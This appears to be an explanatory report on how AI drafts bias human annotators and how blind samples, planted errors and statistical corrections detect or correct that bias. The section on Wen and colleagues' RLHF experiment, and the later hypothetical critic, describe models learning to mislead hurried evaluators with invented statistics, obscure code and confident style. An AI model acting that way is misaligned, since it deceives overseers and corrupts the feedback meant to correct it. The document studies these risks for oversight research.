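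First answers can also mislead. An annotator who knows an AI draft is coming may answer carelessly, and the system will then record a correction on an item the annotator could have got right alone. This makes the AI look more useful than it is. An annotator who has seen hundreds of drafts may also have picked up the AI's patterns, so even the first answer would not be fully independent of the AI.

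People may also stick to an answer because they have already committed to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms alone, then again four weeks later, when they could see both the AI's output and their own first rating. The paper warns that this measures how people reassess an earlier answer, not how they would read the images independently with AI. The trainees had AI drafts, but they were reading scans rather than overseeing an AI.

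### Cognitive forcing

Judging first is one kind of cognitive forcing, adding a step that makes people think before they accept advice. Doctors use such steps, including checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three cognitive forcing steps with 199 crowdworkers. Participants saw a picture of a meal, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but on a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrate.

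In one forcing design, participants answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the suggestion at once or had no AI. None of the participants had a deadline or an oversight task.

| Found the main source of carbohydrate | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
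|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The harm H was therefore 41 percentage points when the suggestion appeared at once and 22 with the forcing designs. With forcing, the share of people who followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient fell from 64% to 48%. But overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also took less of the AI's good advice. The table implies that when the AI was right, accuracy was about 72% with immediate suggestions and 67% with forcing.

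The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment does not show that judging first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than immediate suggestions. Across all the designs, people handled the AI's errors best when using the designs they liked and trusted least. A project that lets annotators vote on an interface could therefore choose the one that produces the most over-reliance.

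Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking (high "need for cognition"). When the AI was wrong, these people made the best overall replacement 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without it. The rest improved only from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. On the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by a similar amount (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). Forcing may make almost anyone look again, which helps only if they can then work out the answer.

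Forcing steps do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* notes that some researchers have found forcing can worsen automation bias, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors. An annotator who meets the same extra step several hundred times a day may start clicking through it.

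### Experts who judge before seeing the AI

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of making a judgment before seeing the AI's output. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those that scored at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. The task resembles annotation with suggested labels, but the radiologists were not overseeing an AI and had no time limit.

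| | AI from the start | AI after a first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Marked a finding present when the AI flagged it | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per X-ray | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |
| X-rays on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The two accuracy rows cover only the findings on which radiologists are least likely to disagree, where the answer key is most reliable.

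The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. Their final answers were almost the same as their blind ones, so the experiment is close to a comparison of assisted and blind work. On that reading, seeing the AI from the start produced a gain of about 2 points and a harm of about 4. With so few radiologists, both could be due to chance.

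The flags give clearer evidence of anchoring. Findings that scored just under 60% should look much like those that scored just over it, but only those just over it had a flag. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start marked 20% of findings as present just below the threshold and 48% just above it. Those who judged first marked 25% and 40%. So showing the flag early seems to have added about 13 points to the jump. Most of this influence was on findings not critical to the animal's health.

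Judging first preserved the radiologists' independence partly because they then ignored the AI. This was a drawback because the AI was 94% accurate across all findings and they were only 90% accurate. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people find it disruptive to reopen a diagnosis they have just finished. The similar times are surprising, but individual radiologists averaged anywhere from about one minute to more than six, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

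The doctors in Everett's trial were more willing to revise. The 70 doctors diagnosed written cases based on real patients. One group saw the AI's opinion first. The other answered alone, read a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed, and then had to revise or confirm their answers. This second group's average score rose from 75% to 82%. The group that saw the AI first scored 85%, which was not significantly higher overall, but it did 8.9 points better than the second group on the final diagnosis and next steps.

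The results probably differ from the radiologists' partly because the summary pointed directly to each disagreement, whereas the radiologists had to look through 33 findings for theirs. The AI in Everett's trial also scored slightly higher alone than either group did with its help, which favours seeing its answer early. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so they could not measure over-reliance. The doctors had AI drafts but no oversight task, and everyone worked in a one-hour session.

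A rater who knows too little to judge unaided could read the evidence before the AI's opinion. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated products on Amazon after reading the description, then again after seeing an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves, in one order or the other. The summary swayed people more when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. The experiment had no oversight task or time limit, and it measured opinions rather than accuracy.

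### Two annotation interfaces and a different division of labour

Duolingo, the language-learning company behind *WhoSaidIt*, withheld the model's labels until its annotators had given their own. When it relabelled part of the data, a senior expert, rather than the original annotator, reviewed selected items on which the annotator and a model disagreed. The expert kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The expert had no first answer to defend, although the model's label could still influence the decision. This review would miss mistakes that the annotator and the model shared, which only a random audit could catch.

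KALEIDOSCOPE, the GovTech workflow that Tan and colleagues describe, shows the AI's label from the start but makes reviewers choose from the full list of labels, so agreeing takes about as much effort as disagreeing. This differs from a form where only reviewers who reject the AI's label have to type. But a reviewer can still select the AI's label without reading the chatbot's answer. Neither team tested its interface against another or varied the time allowed, so these examples don't show whether either design works.

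Dietz proposes that people write the criteria and AI only finds passages that meet them. In her prototype, an expert reads answers from several AI systems in random order, with the systems' names hidden. The expert highlights important passages or writes notes, such as one about avocado exports attracting criminal gangs in Mexico, and marks each point as something an answer must have, should have or avoid. The AI rewords the note as a standard question, which the expert can edit. It then shows which passages match, so the expert can see whether the wording is too broad or too narrow before committing to it.

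Writing criteria also takes less of an expert's time per answer as the number of answers grows. If an expert spends 20 minutes writing criteria for one question and the AI applies them to 40 answers, the expert spends 30 seconds per answer. Judging each answer alone for a minute would take twice as long.

The AI can still miss a passage that uses unusual wording, and nobody will look for a flaw that the criteria leave out. Dietz acknowledges that the answers on the screen may also influence which criteria the expert thinks of. The prototype lets experts adjust the weight of each criterion while checking that the ranking of systems fits their informal impression, which could build that impression into the scores. The prototype is designed for real oversight work, but Dietz reports no test with users.

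### The cost in a fixed shift

Suppose an annotator spends 60 seconds on an item with the AI's label in view from the start, and judging first adds 20 seconds. A four-hour shift is then long enough for 180 items instead of 240, so throughput falls by a quarter. In general, if an item takes t seconds and judging first adds a seconds, the share of throughput lost is

a / (t + a).

Having people answer before they see the AI's answer may reduce their output less on long tasks. In Everett's study, doctors averaged 631 seconds per case when they saw the AI first and 688 when they answered first, but the difference was not significant. Leaving out six doctors who had not followed the instructions raised the answer-first average to 723 seconds. At these speeds, doctors who answered first would complete 8% to 13% fewer cases in the same time.

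Suppose the AI is wrong on a fifth of the items, and annotators who see its label from the start catch half of its errors. In a shift of 240 items, they catch 24 of 48 errors. Annotators who judge first get through only 180 items in a shift, which contain 36 errors, so they have to catch two-thirds of them to match that total. If they catch 60%, they find about 22.

Whether that is an improvement depends on what the labels are for. If unreviewed answers go straight to users, catching 24 errors is better than catching 22. If the labels will be used as an answer key for testing an AI judge, their quality matters more. About 8% of the judge-first labels would contain an AI error that the annotator missed, compared with 10% of the others.

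The developer may instead keep the 60-second limit and split it into 40 seconds for the first judgment and 20 for the revision. When there are only two labels, annotators who independently make the same mistake as the AI will see that it agrees with them and will rarely change their answer. Final answers are therefore unlikely to be more accurate than first answers on the items the AI gets wrong.

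Suppose annotators are right on 50% of these items when they can see the AI's label for the full minute. If they instead judge alone for 40 seconds, suppose they are right on 55%. If they keep 80% of those right answers after seeing the label, they end up right on 44%, which is worse than seeing the label from the start. If they keep 95%, they end up right on 52%, which is better. Asking for a hurried judgment before showing the label is worthwhile if people can learn something useful about the item in that time and are willing to keep their answer when the label disagrees.

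There is some evidence that judging first still helps under time pressure. In the alien-medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, hurried people adopted fewer bad recommendations when they answered first than when they saw the recommendation from the start. But if the first answer is close to a guess, as it was for Haduong and Smith's participants, little in it is worth protecting. It is still useful if the annotator marks it as a guess, because the developer can then pass the item on.

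Reviewing fewer items for longer makes sense when accuracy improves quickly with time and developers will use each label repeatedly, as in a test set. It makes less sense when annotators lack the necessary knowledge, since they are unlikely to correct a misunderstood rule by spending another minute on an item. Annotators should also get the extra time before they see the AI draft, because in Zhi and colleagues' essay experiment, people who had a chatbot throughout added almost no arguments of their own with the extra time.

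A developer could also require a first judgment only on the items where an error would do the most harm. If a quarter of the items need the extra 20 seconds, the average rises to 65 seconds and throughput falls by only about 8%. But showing the AI's output from the start on some items and after a first judgment on others may affect how people use the AI on the remaining items. Swaroop's participants relied more on recommendations shown from the start when they got such recommendations only some of the time, though there was no significant difference under time pressure.

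### Warnings, incentives and feedback

Warning people about bias takes almost no time, but it is probably a weak substitute for changing when they see the AI draft. *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (2025) argues that being aware of bias is not enough to prevent it, and recommends procedures that control the order in which experts see information. People are also unlikely to correct for an influence they have not noticed. Wang and colleagues found that participants consistently rated customer reviews as more helpful than AI summaries, even when the summaries had influenced them more.

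Incentives can help. In Shaw and Nave's study, pay and feedback together roughly doubled how often participants rejected wrong advice. With a judge-first display, a developer could pay annotators for the accuracy of both their first and final answers, which would give them a reason to take the first one seriously. Paying them for disagreeing with the AI would also reward them for rejecting correct labels.

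Feedback can teach people how often the AI is wrong and on which kinds of items, but it requires a reliable answer key. If the people who wrote the key had already seen the AI's labels, the feedback may mark annotators wrong for catching the AI's mistakes.

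## How adopted errors enter training data and how blind samples reveal them

Many projects have several people label each item, then keep the majority's answer. Voting works well against mistakes people make independently, but raters who all see the same AI draft can all adopt the same mistake.

### Five raters and one AI label

Suppose five raters choose between two labels, and each is right 75% of the time when working alone. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right on 89.6% of items. Now suppose all five see a label from an AI that is right 85% of the time. On each item, each rater copies the AI's label with probability 0.4 and otherwise judges alone.

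When the AI is right, each rater is right with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.85. When the AI is wrong, a rater can be right only by judging alone, so the probability is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

| | Blind | With the AI's label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right where the AI is right | 89.6% | 97.3% |
| Majority right where the AI is wrong | 89.6% | 40.7% |
| Majority right overall | 89.6% | 88.8% |
| Two raters agree with each other | 62.5% | 70.9% |
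| All five agree | 23.8% | 38.8% |

Overall accuracy falls by less than a percentage point, but the majority lets through 59% of the AI's errors instead of about 10%. Adding raters would make this worse. With fifteen, the majority would be right on only 35% of the items the AI gets wrong, compared with 98% if they worked blind. Suppose each rater is right with probability a when working alone and copies the AI with probability c. Adding raters then lets more of the AI's errors through whenever (1 − c)a is below one half. Raters who are 75% accurate reach that point when they copy more than a third of the time.

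When raters copy the AI's answer, they agree with each other more often, whether or not that answer is right. A manager who treats agreement as a sign of quality would think the labels had improved.

The example assumes that each rater decides independently whether to copy. If a persuasive draft instead led all five raters to copy it on the same 40% of items, the majority would be right on 54% of the AI's errors and 87.8% of items overall. The problem would be slightly milder but just as hard to see in the overall score.

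### What repeated agreement is worth

Statisticians often convert a panel with shared errors into an equivalent number of independent voters. For k voters whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

In the example, r is about 0.12, so the five assisted raters are equivalent to about 3.4 independent ones. Even that figure is too high, because their shared errors are concentrated on the items where the developer most needs a second opinion.

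AI judges also make correlated errors, even without human involvement. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine AI judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items; if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one item in the whole test. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent votes, even when all ten agreed. A developer therefore can't correct for anchoring in a human panel simply by adding AI judges.

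In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) studied what a quality-control system should do when errors are shared. The system starts with a label and can ask someone to check it, get a replacement label, send the item to a final arbiter, or stop.

Suppose a checker passes a correct label 73% of the time and a wrong one 27% of the time. A system that treats checks as independent will multiply the odds that a label is right by about 2.7 after every pass, so three passes raise the estimated probability from 50% to 95%. If a shared bias makes checkers pass a particular wrong label 73% of the time too, passes will outnumber failures, and the estimated probability that this label is right will climb toward 100%. Yang and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the bias makes checkers pass a wrong label more than half the time.

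The JABER method tracks two explanations for a run of passes: the label is right, or it is wrong and the checkers share a bias. If both explanations predict passes equally often, more checks of the same kind can't show which is true. Suppose the label initially has a 70% chance of being right, and there is an independent 30% chance of a bias. JABER's confidence then settles at about 84%, however many of these checks it runs. Further progress requires a source that the bias affects differently. If the raters have all seen an AI draft, that source has to be someone who hasn't seen it.

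The evidence for JABER is much weaker than the theory behind it. Yang and colleagues tested it with simulations and AI judges rather than human annotators, and did not study time limits. In a fact-checking test with 40 claims, the AI checkers received shared background notes, some of which were misleading. One note gave the wrong publication date for *The Hobbit*, and both the checker and the model supplying a replacement label followed it. JABER estimated a chance of about 76% that the resulting label was right, but still sent the claim to an arbiter that had not seen the note, and the arbiter corrected the error.

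JABER got all 40 labels right, compared with 39 for a version that treated checks as independent, a difference too small to mean much. A simple rule that called the arbiter whenever a replacement label disagreed with the original also got all 40 right, although JABER cost 30% less. Most of the benefit may therefore come from having an arbiter who has not seen the misleading note, rather than from the more complicated calculation.

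On a separate set of deliberately tricky comparisons, follow-up AI judgments supported the first answer 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% when it was wrong, so their agreement was almost no evidence that it was right.

### From adopted labels to trained models

When several annotators rank the same output, developers combine their rankings before using them to train a reward model, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes. The combined data doesn't show the reward model when some of those rankings came from the same AI draft.

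In the five-rater example, the blind majority is wrong on 10.4% of items and the assisted majority on 11.2%. These error rates are similar, but only 15% of the blind majority's errors fall on items that the AI got wrong, compared with 80% of the assisted majority's. A reward model trained on enough data can average out scattered mistakes. But if the AI keeps making the same kind of mistake and raters adopt it, the reward model can learn that pattern.

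The same labels also inflate the AI's scores when a developer grades it against them, as happened with GPT-4's F1 scores in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. Dietz adds that when an AI judge resembles the system it is judging, its scores can partly reflect whether an answer sounds like a language model wrote it. Anyone who used adopted labels to check the judge would miss this fault.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on how training exploits weak evaluation, before most of this work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they trained small language models to maximise substitutes for human approval. People with a time limit, who did not supply the training reward, then judged outputs from before and after training.

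In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One reward model for this task was trained on judgments of similar arguments that people had made without a time limit. Another was trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the other task, the model wrote a program and earned a reward if the program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests. The evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

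| | Questions, reward from similar judgments | Questions, reward from chatbot preferences | Programs, reward from two easy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

People approved more of the outputs after training, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. Evaluators seemed to try as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. After training, the model's wrong arguments were more consistent, and some included invented statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

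Evaluators had a real oversight task, and the model's arguments worked much like AI drafts on the question task. But everyone had the same time limit for each task, so the experiment can't show whether more time would have protected them.

Later work has weakened the experiment considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models weren't given the passages at all. A model trained this way can only get better at sounding right, because it can't learn to answer correctly.

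Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the chatbot-preference reward, using full passages, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw reward rising while accuracy fell. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, but they still did not see reward rising while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain with the other two rewards. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had also lost text.

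According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. This is partly right, because the passages average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly a quarter of an hour's reading, so an evaluator with three minutes can't read everything either. But a hurried person can still look up the relevant paragraph, which the reward model could not do. The experiment therefore fairly illustrates what happens when nobody rewarding an answer can check it, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in ordinary training.

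Other evidence is consistent with the original claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a top rating to more than 80% but also increased misleading language. On questions about politics, vague "weasel words" became about 10% more common. The experiment did not test the effects of time pressure or of showing raters AI drafts. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they object to the evidence about how strongly this incentive affects models in ordinary training.

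### A critic that raters agree with

A developer might also train a critic by rewarding it whenever raters accept its critiques. None of these experiments trained a critic this way, so any conclusion about the effects is an inference from the evidence on raters.

The invented raters from earlier accept 85% of sound critiques and 30% of false ones when they have time, but 65% and 50% when they are hurried. A critic that replaces a false critique with a sound one therefore raises its chance of a reward by 55 percentage points with unhurried raters, but by only 15 with hurried ones. If a longer and more confident style raises acceptance by 20 points whether or not the critique is sound, hurried raters reward the critic more for that style than for being right.

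Even a critic that never says anything false could learn to list trivial faults to get more reward, because raters can confirm a spelling mistake faster than a flaw in the logic. Raters also would not penalize it for leaving out a serious flaw that they missed as a result. The share of OpenAI's code-review comments that engineers act on would have the same weakness if used as a reward.

A safer reward would depend on whether the critic found flaws that people had identified without reading its critique. This requires blind judgments, which a developer also needs to find out whether raters are adopting errors.

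### How many blind items it takes

A developer can hide the AI draft on a random share of items while keeping the raters, instructions and time allowance the same. A computer should choose these items, because if a manager picks the ones that look easy enough to judge without the draft, the comparison will be between different kinds of work.

The simplest use of this blind share needs no answer key. The system still records the AI's label on the blind items, so the developer can compare how often people agree with the label when they can and can't see it. This comparison measures only how much seeing the label shifts people's answers toward it. Detecting a rise in agreement from 62% to 67% takes about 1,430 items in each group.

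To measure over-reliance, the developer has to look at items where the AI is wrong. Suppose blind raters are right on 70% of those, and the developer wants to detect a fall to 65% among raters who see the draft. A standard approximation for the number of items in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (its power). The calculation is

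7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,370.

The AI is wrong on all of those items. If it errs on 15% of ordinary items, each group needs about 1,370 / 0.15, or roughly 9,150 ordinary items.

| Fall in accuracy on the AI's errors | AI errors needed per group | Ordinary items per group if the AI errs on 15% | Ordinary items per group if the AI errs on 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 65% | 1,370 | 9,150 | 27,500 |
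| 70% to 60% | 350 | 2,350 | 7,050 |
| 70% to 50% | 90 | 600 | 1,800 |

A large project can afford enough ratings to look for a ten-point fall, and even a small one could detect a twenty-point fall. But someone also has to establish which AI labels are wrong, and that may cost more than the ratings.

The effect of hurry takes far more data to measure because it requires comparing two differences. Suppose over-reliance is 5 points without a time limit and 10 with one. Detecting that change takes about 2,800 AI errors in each of four groups, or around 74,000 ordinary items in total if the AI errs on 15% of them. This helps explain why the experiments on time limits left the question open.

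These figures are correct only if every judgment is independent. A hundred ratings from one person provide less information than a hundred from different people, so the developer could need more ratings. Giving every rater both blind and assisted items helps, because differences in skill between raters then affect both sets of items equally.

### Planting errors

As the AI improves, its natural errors become so rare that studying them takes a very large number of items. Developers can plant more errors by showing raters a wrong AI label on items whose correct answer the developers already know. If an AI errs on 5% of items and the developer plants an error on another tenth of them, the number of items needed falls from the table's 27,500 to about 9,500. For the planted items, the developer must store the known answer rather than the rater's label, so that the planted errors can't enter the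 training data.

Planted errors also give people a reason to check. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows why paying for accuracy alone eventually fails as the AI improves. Suppose checking a label takes effort the rater values at 50 cents and catches 80% of errors. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, checking is worthwhile only if a correct label earns at least $0.50 / (0.05 × 0.8) = $12.50. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the minimum rises to $62.50. Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy can avoid this growth.

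If the developer plants an error in 10% of items and pays raters $6.25 for each one they catch, checking remains worthwhile however good the AI becomes, and the bonuses cost an average of 50 cents per item. This assumes that raters know the odds and respond rationally to them. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only on simulated workers, and some of the experiments on pay suggest that real people keep trusting a wrong AI even when money is at stake.

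Human reviewers often miss planted errors. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience rate 12 educational videos, first blind and then with an AI judge's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The raters flagged 44% of the 26 planted errors, and wrongly flagged 10% of the scores that were about right. They caught 55% of the errors off by four points and 29% of those off by two.

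Raters who missed an error usually did not adopt it. They had already recorded their own scores, and going by the reported percentages, only about 11 of 312 ratings moved towards a planted error. This is further evidence that people who judge first tend to keep their answers. A detection rate therefore measures how well people check the AI, but not how often its errors reach the final labels.

Agreement among the raters rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. People who see the same AI scores should agree more even if the scores are wrong, so the rise alone can't show that the AI helped, though Dong and colleagues treat it as independent evidence that it did. Average error also fell, by 0.14 points against an answer key that drew on the AI's comments and by 0.05 to 0.10 against the raters' own blind consensus. The raters had AI drafts and were checking an AI judge, but the study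 did not compare time limits.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of planted errors. They missed omissions about as often as false statements. A developer should therefore plant both kinds of error, since an AI's own errors will include omissions.

Raters may find artificial errors unusually easy or hard to spot, so the choice of which errors to plant matters. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that annotators corrected in the past. These look natural, but someone has already caught them, so a team that plants only these will probably overestimate how many errors its raters catch. Errors found only when an expert judged an item blind would make a harder and more useful test.

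### Correcting an estimate with a blind sample

Careful blind labels can also correct the conclusions a developer draws from a much larger set of assisted labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents the method for scientists who have many machine predictions and a few trusted measurements. A developer can use assisted labels as the predictions and blind labels as the measurements.

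Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers contain a serious error. Assisted raters label N answers. On a separate random sample of n answers, the developer collects an assisted label and also a blind label from an expert. If f is the assisted label and Y the expert's, each counted as 1 for an error and 0 for none, the corrected estimate is

(average of f over the N answers) − (average of f − Y over the n answers).

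The first part uses the large set, and the second removes the average mistake in the assisted labels.

Say assisted raters find errors in 12% of 10,000 answers. In the sample of 500, assisted raters find errors in 11% and the experts in 16%. The average of f − Y is −5 points, so the corrected estimate is 12 + 5 = 17%. Its 95% confidence interval is

± 1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N).

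If the experts and assisted raters disagree on 7% of the sample, the combined estimate has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. The 500 expert labels alone would give an estimate of 16% with a margin of about 3.2 points. Adding the assisted labels narrows the margin as much as having experts label another 420 answers would, and the bias in the assisted labels no longer distorts the result.

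If the assisted labels are very poor, including them can widen the margin instead. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a later version of the method that multiplies f by an adjustable weight in both parts of the formula. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, and a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the expert labels alone. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) notes that treating machine labels as real observations can also bias regression results, and that a smaller set of human labels can correct them.

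Planted errors allow a rougher correction when experts are scarce. If raters change 6% of the AI's labels and catch 60% of planted errors, the AI was probably wrong on about 10%. Yin and colleagues propose an estimator that makes a similar adjustment for missed errors. The correction works only if raters catch natural errors at the assumed rate and do not change correct labels.

### What the correction leaves in place

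A corrected average does not fix individual labels. In the chatbot example, the developer learns that about 17% of answers contain errors, but not which unflagged answers contain them. A reward model trained on the original labels would still learn from every adopted mistake. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to fitting simple models such as logistic regression, but their main proof does not cover training a large neural network. In practice, the developer can either relabel the kinds of items on which the sample shows the most adoption or leave them out of training.

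The method also assumes that the blind labels are right. If a developer used the five blind raters' majority vote as the trusted measurement, an AI that is really 85% accurate would appear to be about 78% accurate, because the vote is wrong on a tenth of items. Blind raters can also share a misconception. In Dong's study, all 12 raters accepted a video's false claim about when DNA replicates during cell division, which the AI judge correctly flagged as wrong.

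Measuring adoption and correcting an estimate require different blind samples. To measure adoption, blind raters should have the same time limit as the other raters, so that the only difference is whether they saw the AI's draft. To correct an estimate, blind raters should have as much time and expertise as the item needs, because a hurried label may be wrong even without the AI's influence.

The sample must also come from the same pool as the labels it corrects. If a developer sends people only the items the AI was least confident about, a blind sample of those items won't include the errors the AI made with confidence. Even a properly random sample can miss rare failures. If one answer in a thousand is dangerous, a blind sample of 500 has about a 60% chance of including no dangerous answers.
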